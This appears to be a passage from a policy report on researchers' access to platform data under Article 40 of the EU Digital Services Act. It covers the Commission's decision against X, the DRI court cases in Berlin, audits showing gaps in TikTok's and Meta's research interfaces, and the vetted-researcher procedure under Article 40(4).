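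Few applicants got that far. By 8 May 2024, X had approved 12 applications and rejected 243, an approval rate of 4.7%.

### The case against X

The Commission opened its proceedings in December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024. The final decision also covers X's blue checkmarks, which misled users about whether an account was verified, and its advertising repository, which was hard to search and unreliable. Bekavac and Palmieri put the part of the fine that concerns researchers' access at €40 million. The Commission addressed the decision to three companies in the X group and to Elon Musk personally, treating them as a single economic unit. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) traces this concept to EU competition law.

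X complained that the Commission had relied on interviews, arguing that the Commission could steer them and that, unlike formal requests for information, they carry no penalty for misleading answers. The Commission drew on exchanges with more than 20 researchers and experts, but much of its most damaging evidence came from X's own files.

X had no procedure for Article 40(12) requests for the first ten weeks after the obligation took effect on 28 August 2023. Researchers could buy access to the commercial API or, according to X, write to a general email address for questions about EU rules. X had not told researchers that they could use this address to request data, and it admitted that none had done so.

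X defended charging for access by pointing out that researchers often pay for data and can get grants to do so. The Commission answered that platforms "shall give" access, which means free access. Even if a fee were lawful, it could not exceed the cost of supplying the data. The grant X cited as an example would have paid for six weeks of the Pro tier.

X introduced its form on 9 November 2023. The Commission found that the new procedure was still inadequate in four areas: eligibility, review, the amount of data researchers could get, and the ban on collecting data independently.

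**Eligibility.** X rejected 123 of the 243 applications, saying that the research was not "solely" about systemic risks in the EU. The Commission examined four of these rejections in detail. One project had EU funding and had already obtained data from other very large platforms, but X's staff noted that it seemed to be about misinformation in general rather than a particular systemic risk. In another case, the staff had recorded no reason before sending the standard rejection. X later argued that some of these applicants should have linked their topic to its algorithms or other design features.

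X called these rejections isolated mistakes at most, and objected that the Commission had picked cases that looked especially bad. The objection is fair for any estimate of how many rejections were wrong, but X also defended the narrow reading behind them as correct, which suggests a general policy rather than a few careless decisions. The policy also affected successful applicants. One told the Commission that they had deliberately written a cautious proposal about election misinformation, and X still asked three times for confirmation that the project would not go beyond it.

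X also rejected two applicants because they worked outside the EU, after questioning them for months even though it had known their universities from the start. It argued that the DSA protects users in the EU and that sending data abroad creates privacy risks. The Commission found no location requirement in Article 40(12) and noted that X already sold API access to customers outside the EU. X also instructed staff, in its internal guidelines, to reject applicants without a suitable affiliation. X replied that the Commission had not shown that staff ever did so, but the Commission did not think it had to wait for X to apply an unlawful rule.

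The Commission criticised the questions about board members and shareholders too, but in the end did not count them towards the breach.

X received 143 applications in the last weeks of 2023 and approved none before 26 January 2024. It notified successful API applicants on only two dates, regardless of when they had applied, which the Commission took as a sign that X was delaying some approvals. Most rejected applicants received a standard message that named a requirement but did not explain why they had not met it. X did not read replies to that message.

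X said it answered almost all applicants within days and that the DSA did not oblige it to give detailed reasons. The Commission replied that the quick answers were mostly acknowledgements or rejections, and that researchers could not correct or challenge a decision they did not understand.

X's limit of a million posts a month was a tenth of what Twitter's academic programme had allowed, and researchers learned of it only after they were approved. X pointed out that one applicant had wanted only 250,000 posts a month, and that other platforms set lower limits. The Commission considered both points largely irrelevant, because Article 40(12) entitles researchers to whatever data their project needs, if the amount is proportionate. One researcher told X in March 2024 that the quota was too small, answered its questions for months, and apparently still had no decision in late September.

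The Commission dropped its objection to the six-month limit. X had explained that this was only an initial period and that it had extended access for all four researchers who asked, although the extensions came after the preliminary findings. The Commission now accepts that the right duration depends on the project.

X's terms of service prohibited all scraping without its written consent. X argued that it could grant consent but no researcher had asked, and that a right to scrape would strain its servers, expose users and reduce its sales of API access. It also argued that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right to controlled access, but not a right to collect the data themselves.

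The Commission relied on recital 98, under which platforms should not prevent eligible researchers from using public data. In its view, requiring these researchers to ask first is itself an undue delay, because they can collect what is on the page without X's help. It did not object to technical checks that identify ineligible scrapers. According to Marsh and Seiling, researchers who scrape without asking would therefore still risk being blocked and then having to prove to X that they qualify. Scraping also raises questions under copyright and contract law.

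For audits of personalisation, this last finding may matter more than the other three. X's API supplies posts but cannot show how a feed changes in response to what a user does. The Commission considers automated collection indispensable for such research because researchers have to probe a recommender system and record how it responds. This nearly describes work with test accounts, though it is unsettled whether a feed that X shows to a single logged-in account is publicly accessible.

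X also argued more generally that Article 40(12) was too unclear to enforce until the Commission issued detailed rules, and that without guidance it had to be careful with users' data, which hostile governments or competitors might seek under the pretext of research. The Commission replied that its power to make detailed rules covers other paragraphs of Article 40, and that paragraph 12 applies without them. The privacy argument was even weaker, because X sold the same data to commercial customers, rarely mentioned privacy or security in its rejections, and used its standard rejection email to invite applicants to look at the paid tiers.

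### The action plan and X's appeal

X had 90 working days to submit a plan for correcting the breaches over advertising and researchers' access. The European Board for Digital Services, on which the national coordinators sit, gave its opinion on the plan on 15 June 2026. It found the proposed changes partly adequate but the plan as a whole insufficient, because it considered the arrangements for auditing those changes insufficient.

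The Commission accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. In the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 16 July, X's commitments on researchers' access are to:

- improve and speed up the screening of applications;
- provide the data free of charge;
- change its terms so that they no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data.

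X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make the changes. An external auditor will then assess them, and X must carry out any recommendations in full.

Bekavac and Palmieri think these measures respond to almost every point in the decision, but doubt how much data they will produce. X promises "appropriate volumes" without defining them. Its new terms will no longer prohibit scraping but will not give researchers permission to do it, so their ability to scrape will depend largely on whether X blocks them by technical means. Bekavac and Palmieri also worry that the auditor will check only that a form, a fee waiver and a new contract exist. They would prefer the auditor to compare what the API returns with what users see, which they have shown to be feasible on Instagram and TikTok.

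Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, objects to X's promise not to exclude eligible researchers "in error", because the phrase implies that earlier exclusions were honest mistakes. He cites the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory's tracker, where researchers share their correspondence with platforms. None of the applicants to X in the tracker had obtained direct access. Researchers submit these cases voluntarily, so the tracker probably omits some approvals, but its results are consistent with the very low approval rate in X's own records. Samuel does not expect to know whether X has changed until researchers apply again.

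The plan could also lose its legal basis, because X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the department accuses the Commission of trying to regulate American companies that do not operate or have a presence in the EU. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU has a sovereign right to make such laws and that the case against X is solid. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has also asked to intervene, because it wants researchers to be heard in a case that will affect their access to every platform.

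The American argument concerns whom the EU may regulate, so the court could annul the decision on that ground alone without deciding what Article 40(12) means. A ruling on scraping, or on the meaning of "solely", would have a much wider effect because it would also bind the Commission in its cases against other platforms.

### Meta, TikTok and AliExpress

The Commission opened proceedings over the same obligation against TikTok, AliExpress, Facebook and Instagram between February and April 2024, and against Temu that October. On 24 October 2025 it preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were in breach. It thought their procedures and tools might be too burdensome, and that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data.

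These findings go further than the complaint against X by also addressing the quality of what researchers receive. X mostly kept researchers out, whereas Meta and TikTok run established research tools. Preliminary findings do not establish a breach. The companies can respond, and can still avoid a fine by offering commitments that the Commission accepts. It is unclear whether either case has since gone further on researchers' access.

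In June 2025 the Commission made a set of commitments by AliExpress legally binding, including one on researchers' access to public data. Peers describes such commitments as, in effect, a settlement. They can bring improvements sooner than a contested case, and the Commission can fine a company that breaks them. But a settlement produces no finding on what Article 40(12) requires, so researchers cannot cite it against another platform as they can now cite the X decision.

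### Going to court without the Commission

The Commission took almost two years to reach its decision on X, which is too long for a team that wants to study an election next month. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit in Berlin, has therefore tried to enforce Article 40(12) itself, with help from the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which brings strategic lawsuits. EU DisinfoLab describes DRI's action as one of the first private attempts to enforce the DSA, and the first about data access.

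Democracy Reporting International (DRI) first sued X on 4 February 2025 over data for a study of that month's German federal election. Less than 72 hours later, the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to grant access (Euronews, 2025). According to DRI's *Court Orders X to Allow Our Research on the German Elections*, the order covered all publicly available data on the platform until shortly after the vote.

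The court heard the parties in May, and DRI eventually lost because it had waited too long to sue. German courts grant urgent orders only to applicants who act quickly, normally within one or two months of learning about the problem. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), written by DRI's policy officer and two GFF lawyers, gives this account but still calls the case a partial victory, because the court rejected X's main argument, that German courts had no jurisdiction.

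DRI acted faster when it next requested data from X, this time to look for networks of fake accounts and foreign interference in the 2026 Hungarian parliamentary election. It set X strict deadlines for a reply and, when X refused, went straight back to the Berlin Regional Court. A different judge held that the court had no jurisdiction and dismissed the application, so DRI appealed.

Under EU rules, claimants normally must sue a company where it is established, which for X means Ireland. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues consider that unrealistic for most researchers, because litigation there is expensive and the loser can face heavy costs. The rules make an exception for torts, which are civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. The DSA has no jurisdiction rule of its own for such claims. On 17 February 2026 Berlin's higher regional court, the Kammergericht, treated the refusal of data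 as a tort and accepted the case. It ordered X to give DRI access through its API, without a quota, until 30 June.

The judges also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without waiting for a regulator. The court rejected X's arguments that only individuals can be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims, as well as its unspecific complaints about data protection. It considered access to public data from 1 January to 30 June proportionate for a study of a spring election. *Data access under the DSA*, by Hausfeld, the law firm that represented DRI in the second case, describes the judgment as final.

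Researchers can enforce the right themselves, at least in Berlin and when the matter is urgent. Election research suits this urgent procedure because the harm from delay is obvious and the link to a systemic risk is clear. A team that wants to know whether a platform's public job adverts favour men would find it harder to explain why it cannot wait for an ordinary trial.

Other courts might also disagree with the Kammergericht. German courts often follow the rulings of higher courts but do not have to, and courts in other member states have even less reason to follow the Kammergericht. In October 2026, Peers noted that it was not yet clear from EU case law whether private parties can enforce the DSA at all. A ruling from the Court of Justice would settle this for the whole EU.

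Researchers face pressure even when they win in court. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that X's lawyers portrayed the Hungarian study as an attempt to interfere in the election, and that the House Judiciary Committee has published the names of European disinformation researchers, some of them connected with DRI. They also list questions the judgment leaves open, including what counts as "publicly accessible" and what researchers can do if the data they receive are inaccurate or incomplete.

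## How complete the data from platforms' research interfaces are

Platforms usually provide public data through a research interface, a tool that approved researchers use to query the platform's data. Some interfaces are APIs that send records to the researcher's computer. Others are closed environments, where researchers can analyse records but not export them. In both cases the platform decides which data to include. Several teams have checked what is missing, mainly on TikTok and Instagram, by collecting posts another way and then looking for them in the interface.

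### From application to result

If Meta approves the NGO's study of apprenticeship posts on Instagram, the NGO can search by word and date range in the Meta Content Library, a website covering public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The search returns the matching posts with their text, pictures, date and numbers of likes, comments and views.

For statistical work, the NGO would use the library's API, which runs only in Meta's Secure Research Environment or an approved equivalent. It can analyse records there in Python, R or Stata and publish the resulting tables and graphs. Meta's *Frequently asked questions* prohibit exporting the API's records or uploading other datasets, and the environment deletes researchers' files on the first of every month. Researchers approved by one of two outside data centres can also download posts from the website, but only those of verified or larger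 accounts.

TikTok lets academics extract records through its Research API, but non-academic researchers, such as those at NGOs, have to use its Virtual Compute Environment. There, they first test their code on at most 5,000 records a day, from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. TikTok's staff then check larger queries by hand before releasing any results, according to *TikTok's Research API*, a report by Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit AI Forensics.

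The companies' documentation, including TikTok's *Frequently Asked Questions*, gives these main rules:

| | Meta Content Library (Instagram) | TikTok Research API |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers at not-for-profit academic or research institutions | Researchers at non-profit institutions in the US, the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland |
| Accounts covered | Business and creator accounts, and personal accounts that are verified or have at least 100 followers | Public accounts of users aged 18 or over |
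| Stories (posts that expire) | Only those that users keep on their profile as highlights | None |
| Quota | 500,000 records per researcher in any seven days | 1,000 requests and 100,000 records a day |
| Delays | View counts can be 17 days old | New videos take up to 48 hours to appear, and counts up to ten days to update |

These quotas are large enough for many studies of posts but not for studies of comments, because each comment counts as a record. At Meta's rate, retrieving 3.2 million comments on one post would take more than six weeks.

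### Refusals and waiting times

There seems to be no complete count of how often platforms refuse researchers. X's own records, which show a 4.7% approval rate, cover only that company's first months under the obligation. *Enabling Research with Publicly Accessible Platform Data* (Jaursch, Ohme and Klinger, 2024) analyses early requests to several platforms, but relies on conversations and on cases that researchers chose to report.

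*Exposing Very Large Online Marketplace Platforms' Deliberate Frustration of Data Access Requests* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by Giada Marino about a team that studied products that could harm minors. The team asked five marketplaces for similar data, which makes their waiting times easier to compare. AliExpress gave the team API access within two days. Meta took two months and offered only the standard Content Library. Temu took 78 days and Shein 101, though both then supplied structured tables. Amazon took longer still, and let the team scrape its website instead of sending data.

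This was only one team's experience, but the range is wide for companies with the same duty to answer "without undue delay". The team also had to change its research plan because the platforms supplied different data for different periods.

### What users saw and what researchers could retrieve

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, carried out the most direct test of completeness. They set up two test accounts registered as adult men in Switzerland. One scrolled through Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The other scrolled through TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, around the German federal election. Each account liked posts that a language model identified as relevant to the election, which steered its feed towards politics.

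The accounts received over 4,000 posts in more than 200 hours. Software saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, including data that never appeared on screen. Both feeds recommend only posts from public accounts, so Bekavac and Mayer treated all the saved data as publicly accessible.

Between March and June 2025, the researchers looked for the same posts through the research interfaces. TikTok's API accepts the number in a video's web address, so videos were easy to look up. Meta's library uses different identifiers, so the researchers had to match account names and captions, and check posts by hand if the caption was missing or not unique.

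In one study, researchers could access about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For the posts they could access, they got only 17% of the accompanying data fields on TikTok and 42% on Instagram.

The Instagram figure needs updating. It closely matches the share of Instagram posts that came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers (about 49%), and Meta has since lowered that threshold for viewing posts from personal accounts, to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. Bekavac and Mayer calculate that the current threshold would exclude only 2.5% of the posts. The true share may be even lower, because they applied the threshold to every account, while Meta includes business and creator accounts of any size. But the 25,000-follower threshold still applies to downloading posts from unverified accounts, so researchers who need their own copy of the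 data have gained much less.

On TikTok, posts that had disappeared from the platform could account for most of the gap. By 4 March 2025, about 23% of the posts in the test account's feed were no longer available to users either. Bekavac and Mayer do not estimate how much of the gap each cause explains, because neither platform explains why a particular post is missing. They used only one account per platform, and both accounts followed politics, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the research data would miss from other people's feeds.

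The missing fields could matter as much as the missing posts. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 fields, the library's API returned 100 and its website displayed 14. Many of the omitted fields are probably useless to researchers, but the names of some suggest that they record fact-checks, limits on sharing or reduced distribution. Without them, an auditor who finds a post with few views can't tell whether Instagram held it back or users ignored it.

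### Videos missing from TikTok's API

Entrena-Serrano and colleagues tested TikTok's API on a much larger sample, about 260,000 videos from viewing histories that users had donated for research. The API at first returned nothing for 70,239 of them. The team visited these videos' pages automatically and found that about 36% were no longer public. It retrieved another 18% by repeating its requests. These had been missing partly because of a fault in the API, which sometimes failed to return public videos when a batch of requests also included deleted ones.

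That left about 32,000 videos, one in eight of the whole sample, that anyone could watch on TikTok but researchers could not retrieve. Some came from creators in Canada, whom TikTok's documentation excluded. Almost 10,000 were adverts. A few were TikTok's own, including its chief executive's response to the proposed US ban, which had more than 30 million views. The team could not explain why nearly 15,000 of the videos were missing.

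In a second test, the team took ten videos at random from each of 339 creators who had appeared in the German For You feed. The API returned all ten for 69% of the creators and none for 1.5%, including the British newspaper The Sun, which has 30 million followers on TikTok.

Later tests were more favourable to TikTok. NetLab UFRJ's *Data Not Found* (2026), an index of data access on 15 platforms by a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro and partners at Cambridge, used tests from late 2025. Its chapter on the API, *TikTok*, reports that results were reproducible and matched what users saw in the app. This is compatible with the AI Forensics findings, because NetLab checked the records the API returned, while AI Forensics looked for missing ones.

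According to an entry for 26 February 2026 in its *Changelog*, TikTok has since updated the API to cover all public videos, including those not eligible for the For You feed. This suggests that some of the ineligible videos had been missing, which is worrying for studies of harmful content if TikTok had considered them unsuitable to recommend. All the tests above predate the update, so it is unclear how much of the gap it closed.

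### How deleted posts bias the results

Even an interface that returned every post now on the platform would have survivorship bias, because it would omit posts deleted or removed before researchers collected the data. Platforms remove posts for misinformation, hate speech and manipulation, so the missing posts are more likely than the rest to be relevant to research on systemic risks.

Suppose a platform recommends 10,000 posts during an election campaign, and 500 of them, or 5%, contain false information about how to vote. Over the next month, the platform removes 300 of the 500, and users delete or hide 950 of the other 9,500. A researcher who then queries the interface gets 200 false posts and 8,550 others, and concludes that 2.3% of the posts were false, less than half the true share.

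In general, if *h* is the true share of harmful posts, *s* the proportion of them that survive and *r* the proportion of other posts that survive, then:

observed share = *hs* / (*hs* + (1 − *h*)*r*)

The estimate is too low whenever harmful posts are removed more often than others. This bias also distorts comparisons between platforms. If a second platform recommended the same posts but removed only 100 of the false ones, its share of false posts would appear to be 4.5%, almost twice the first platform's. But if both platforms removed posts only after most people had seen them, their users would have seen about the same amount of false information.

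Bekavac and Mayer measured a similar effect on TikTok. By their last check, 54% of the political posts in the feed were still online, compared with 79% of the others. At those rates, a researcher who collected only the surviving posts would find that 6.8% were political, when the true share in the feed was 9.7%. Political posts are not necessarily harmful, and the study could not establish who had removed them or why. At each of three checks, between a third and two fifths of the missing posts of all kinds had passed 100,000 plays before they disappeared.

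Researchers could correct the estimate if they knew the survival rates, but the interfaces do not supply them. Collecting posts early helps only a little, because a video that disappears before TikTok indexes it may never reach the API. TikTok's terms also require researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever is no longer available, which may include the posts that showed the problem. Meta has similar rules.

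### The platforms' reasons

Companies cite privacy as a reason for leaving out some accounts. Meta describes its follower thresholds as a way of covering "widely-known individuals and organizations", and TikTok excludes minors. The privacy argument has some force, because a tool that can search every teenager's posts is more intrusive than a feed that shows one of those posts to a stranger. It is less convincing for adults whose posts the platform recommends to strangers, and it doesn't explain the absence of The Sun or TikTok's chief executive.

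Companies also allow others to use public data on a large scale. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) criticises platforms for restricting researchers while public data increasingly earn money from advertisers, data brokers and AI training. Bekavac and Mayer add that commercial scraping firms routinely collect richer data than academics are allowed to use. If privacy were the main concern, these uses would probably face controls at least as strict as those on a university with an ethics board.

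Deletion is a better reason for leaving data out. Meta says it clears files every month so that changes in a post's visibility carry over to the research environment, and people who delete an embarrassing post have good reason to want every copy gone. But the GDPR allows researchers to refuse deletion when it would seriously impair their work, while the platforms' rules make no such exception. The rules also treat posts that users deleted out of regret the same as posts that the platform removed for breaking its rules. Ordinary users can't see deleted posts either, but a commercial scraper that copied them in time may still have them. NetLab recommends that companies keep removed content in databases open to audit, and a closed environment would be a sensible place for those databases.

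Security is the usual argument for closed environments. Bekavac and Mayer accept that platforms have to prevent malicious extraction of data. A file of millions of posts is more dangerous than the same posts scattered across an app, which justifies controls on bulk copies. But it hardly justifies a ban on exporting even a few hundred posts that anyone could copy from the screen, especially since other teams may need those posts to check a result.

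Some restrictions probably have more to do with competition. Pierri and colleagues report that platforms have been closing off data to stop rival AI companies from training on them. A contract limiting the data to research would address that concern. In meetings with the same researchers, some platforms preferred not to share data directly and suggested that researchers submit hypotheses for the company to test, which would require auditors to trust the company they were auditing.

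### What complete data would still leave out

Suppose the NGO could retrieve every public post, with accurate counts, and found that the engineering firm's apprenticeship post had 12,000 views. The interface would return that same total whether women and men accounted for 6,000 views each or women for 1,000 and men for 11,000.

An NGO studying a firm's post could not tell from Meta's data how many people saw it, because Meta counts repeated appearances on the same person's screen. The count also doesn't show how high the post was in anyone's feed. If the firm had paid to promote the post as an advert on TikTok, the NGO could look in TikTok's separate advertising library, but NetLab found no breakdown of audiences there.

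TikTok's API can list the videos a user has liked, but not those the user scrolled past. Researchers can use either interface to study which topics or parties get the most views overall, but not to separate the effect of personalisation from the effects of users' own interests and sharing.

The interfaces are more useful for auditing personalisation when researchers already have exposure data from another source. AI Forensics used TikTok's API to add details of each video to donated lists of what people had watched. The same method is much harder with Meta, because its library cannot find a post by its web address and its closed environment does not allow researchers to upload such lists.

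## Vetted access to non-public data under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act

Article 40(4) DSA is the only way researchers can compel a platform to hand over exposure data on users who never volunteered for a study. A Digital Services Coordinator can issue an order, called a reasoned request, that requires a very large platform to give vetted researchers non-public data for one named project. The DSA sets the conditions, and the European Commission's delegated regulation, in force since 29 October 2025, adds the procedure.

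Most of that procedure is still untested. By mid-September 2026, more than ten months after researchers first applied, some applications had failed and no coordinator had approved one, so the steps after approval had not been used.

### A test that needs the platform's own records

Suppose a team at a German university suspects that a video platform with its EU base in Ireland changed its ranking in March, and that the change put more self-harm content into teenagers' feeds. The platform's research interface would return the videos and their total views, but not the viewers' ages. The team could use test accounts to see what a newly registered 14-year-old is shown today, but couldn't use them to find out what real teenagers were shown in February.

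The team therefore wants records of what the platform showed to 40,000 users aged 13 to 17, for eight weeks before the change and eight weeks after it. An increase could have another cause, such as a television series that set off a wave of self-harm videos, so the team wants the same records for 40,000 adults. Say that self-harm videos rose from 12 to 18 in every 10,000 shown to teenagers, and from 10 to 11 in every 10,000 shown to adults. The estimated extra effect on teenagers is:

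(18 − 12) − (11 − 10) = 5 per 10,000 videos

This assumes that without the new ranking both groups' figures would have risen equally, which is doubtful if teenagers were keener on the series. The platform's own A/B test would be better evidence. If the company first tried the new ranking on a random tenth of teenagers, the team could compare that group with the teenagers who still had the old ranking in the same week.

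The team also needs individual histories, because averages can hide large differences between teenagers. Five extra self-harm videos per 10,000 means one more a week for a teenager who sees 2,000 videos a week. But the average would be the same if 99% of teenagers saw no change and 1% saw a hundred more, which would be far more alarming.

### What researchers can ask for

The team would start with the platform's data catalogue. Every very large platform must publish one that describes the data researchers can request and how the company suggests giving access to them. The catalogue should cover in particular data related to the risks that the platform has identified in its annual assessments. For a video app popular with teenagers, those risks ought to include self-harm. Platforms need not list everything, and researchers may request data that the catalogue omits.

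*Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) compares the catalogues that platforms began to publish in November 2025. Meta and Google linked to datasets and APIs that already existed. TikTok, Amazon and Temu provided tables, mostly of quantitative measures. The fashion retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including A/B tests and documents on content moderation. According to Bruns, Katrin Weller of GESIS still found the catalogues superficial in September 2026, and her institute was about to launch a monitor to track them.

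Recital 13 of the delegated regulation is a better guide. Its examples, which are not meant to be complete, fall into seven groups.

| Data named in recital 13 | What the self-harm project might request |
|---|---|
| User data: profiles, networks of relationships, individual histories of exposure and engagement | Each user's age band, and every video shown, with its time and position |
| Interactions, such as comments | Likes and comments on self-harm videos |
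| Content recommendations, including data used to personalise them | How strongly the system expected each user to engage with each video |
| Advert targeting and profiling, including advert prices | Nothing |
| Tests of new features before release, including A/B results | Which users had the new ranking during the test, and what the company measured |
| Content moderation and governance, including changelogs and archives of moderated content | The platform's self-harm labels, the date of the change, and videos it has since removed |
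| Prices, quantities and characteristics of goods and services | Nothing |

The archive of removed videos would be especially valuable, because it could correct the survivorship bias of the research interfaces.

Article 40(3) requires a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithmic systems, including recommender systems, but only to the Commission or the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base. The team could not use Article 40(4) to get the same explanation. Even if the researchers proved that the new ranking gave teenagers more self-harm content, they would have no right to ask the engineers why they chose it. A regulator could ask, perhaps prompted by the researchers' findings.

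The line between data and explanation may be less clear in practice, because platforms must also give vetted researchers whatever they need to understand the data, such as codebooks, changelogs and documentation of the system's architecture. Researchers might learn from a good changelog much of what an engineer could tell them. If a document would expose a significant vulnerability in the service, the platform must inform the coordinator and, where possible, propose an alternative.

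### The application

The team's principal researcher files the application on the Commission's DSA data access portal. A study of several platforms requires a separate application for each.

Article 40(8) sets seven conditions. Four are the same as for public data, covering independence, funding, security and proportionality. Vetted researchers must also:

- belong to a research organisation, as EU copyright law defines it;
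- carry out the project in order to help understand systemic risks in the EU or assess the measures that platforms take against them;
- commit to publishing their results free of charge within a reasonable time after finishing.

The requirement to belong to a research organisation excludes most freelance researchers and journalists, though not all NGOs. Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator and Digital Services Coordinator, accepts in its FAQ *Article 40 DSA* (2025) that "research organisation" may include civil society organisations whose scientific research mainly supports a public-interest mission. Researchers outside the EU can apply too, but any transfer of personal data to them needs a valid mechanism under the GDPR.

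The German team would have to provide proof of employment and a declaration that its members have no commercial interests relevant to the project. It would name each funder, give the amount and duration of each grant, and state whether the funder had already awarded the money. It would describe the data it wants, if possible down to the individual attributes, and the risks of handling them. It would also write a summary that the coordinator can publish.

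It would also need to justify a sample of 40,000 teenagers rather than 400. If the change affected one teenager in a hundred, a sample of 400 would include about four affected teenagers, too few to learn anything from, while a sample of 40,000 would include about 400.

Researchers must justify any request for data that they could get elsewhere. One possible justification is that the data available elsewhere is of poor quality, so a team that needs a complete set of public posts could cite the tests that found videos missing from TikTok's research interface.

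Applicants can easily underestimate how much proof the coordinators expect. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own failed application in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public posts that TikTok's API did not supply properly and non-public data such as reported content and the company's internal moderation guidelines.

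The researchers applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator told them they had failed five of the seven conditions. It said they had not proved that they worked for a research organisation, and had not adequately shown that they were independent, could keep the data secure, needed all the data for the period requested, or could publish results without endangering personal data.

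The applicants worked full time at universities but fell short on affiliation because they had sent documents that were not in English or Irish. The Irish regulator assesses only documents in those languages, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The other, more substantial failings were in the security and data-management plans. The team had written these to the standard that had previously won its members research grants, but that standard was too low.

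Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an application is a legal filing, which a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff should help prepare from the start. They also think they applied too early, before the regulators had issued guidance. Their account covers one case, told only from the applicants' side. But two team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure at the European Research Council, so other early applicants were probably no better prepared.

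### Two coordinators and one decision

The German team can apply to the coordinator in Germany or directly to the one in Ireland, Coimisiún na Meán. If it applies in Germany, the German coordinator makes an initial assessment and forwards the application to the Irish one. Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers in the EU to apply in their own country because it expects many applications.

The Irish regulator makes the decision whether researchers apply to it directly or through the regulator in their own country. Goanta and Iamnitchi had expected Dutch administrative law to cover an application filed in the Netherlands, but learned that the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion and that Irish law governed the procedure. Section 187 of Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), as consolidated by the Law Reform Commission, treats a forwarded application as if the researcher had made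 it to the Irish regulator.

The coordinator has 80 working days from submission to issue a reasoned request or explain why it cannot. It may take longer, for instance because the data would leave the EU, if it gives reasons and a new date. According to Tech Policy Press' *Data Sharing and the Delegated Act of Europe's DSA*, an earlier draft allowed much less time, with five days to check that an application was complete and then 21 working days to send the request to the platform.

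If the team's application succeeds, the reasoned request will set the start and end dates of access and the technical, legal and organisational conditions. The coordinator also publishes an overview on the portal, with the research topic, the platform, the data and the conditions of access.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days from submission, extendable with reasons |
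| Platform asks for an amendment | 15 days from receiving the reasoned request |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days from that decision |
| Coordinator and platform appoint a mediator and begin | 20 working days from the request for mediation |
| Mediation ends | At most 40 working days after it begins |
| Platform gives access | By the date in the reasoned request |
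| Platform reports that access has begun or ended | 3 working days |
| Researchers publish their results | A reasonable period after finishing |

A platform that used every step could keep the matter unresolved for about 33 weeks after the application, even if the coordinator met all its deadlines. Public holidays would add a few days.

Data could also be lost during the wait, because the delegated regulation does not oblige platforms to preserve it while an application is pending. For example, the video platform might delete its exposure logs after 90 days. Eighty working days are about 112 calendar days, so if the team applied on the day of the ranking change, the platform would have deleted the logs from before the change by the time it received a reasoned request. Researchers could ask the platform to keep the logs, but it would not have to agree.

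### The platform's two grounds for objecting

The DSA lets a platform ask for an amendment if it considers itself unable to give access because it does not have access to the data, or because giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The platform must also propose another way of giving access, or other data that would be sufficient for the research.

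If the company says it lacks the data, the coordinator considers whether it has substantiated that claim and whether the problem is permanent. The data may not exist, or encryption may prevent the company from reading them. Deleted logs would clearly count as a permanent problem, though the team might adapt its project to use the remaining data.

Objections based on security or trade secrets require more judgement. Suppose the platform argues that the A/B test would show competitors how it develops its ranking, and offers weekly averages for each age group instead. The coordinator must consider whether the platform has given evidence of the danger, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access already prevent it. If the researchers have signed a confidentiality agreement and can't download the records, a competitor is unlikely to see them. Weekly averages would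 not be sufficient, because they would hide a large increase for a few teenagers.

The platform would have a better case if the team asked for the exact settings of the software that detects self-harm videos. Anyone who learned these settings could make videos that escape detection. The team needs only the labels that the software assigned, so the coordinator could then narrow the request without damaging the study.

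Commercial interests alone do not justify an automatic refusal. The Commission treats them as a reason to change the means of access, for instance by adding security or confidentiality requirements, and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency repeats this position. This approach seems right for most trade-secret objections, though it could push a lot of research into closed environments.

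A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's decision on an amendment can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator can choose whether to take part and whether to invite the researchers. If the two sides fail to agree, the coordinator's decision stands.

The platform can also go to court at any time. Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation expressly gives it a right to appeal against a reasoned request or refuse to comply, so any such right depends on national law. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by the Irish law firm Matheson, advises that a company that thinks the researchers aren't entitled to any data may need to challenge the request promptly under the Irish Broadcasting Act. The firm expects case law to develop quickly. An appeal could delay a project well beyond the 33 weeks above.

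### Responsibility for the personal data

The self-harm project would process sensitive data about children on a large scale, and the coordinator must check that the application gives a legal basis for this. The delegated regulation mentions two legal bases, a task in the public interest and legitimate interest. For special categories of data, it mentions the GDPR's exceptions for substantial public interest and scientific research. It does not mention consent.

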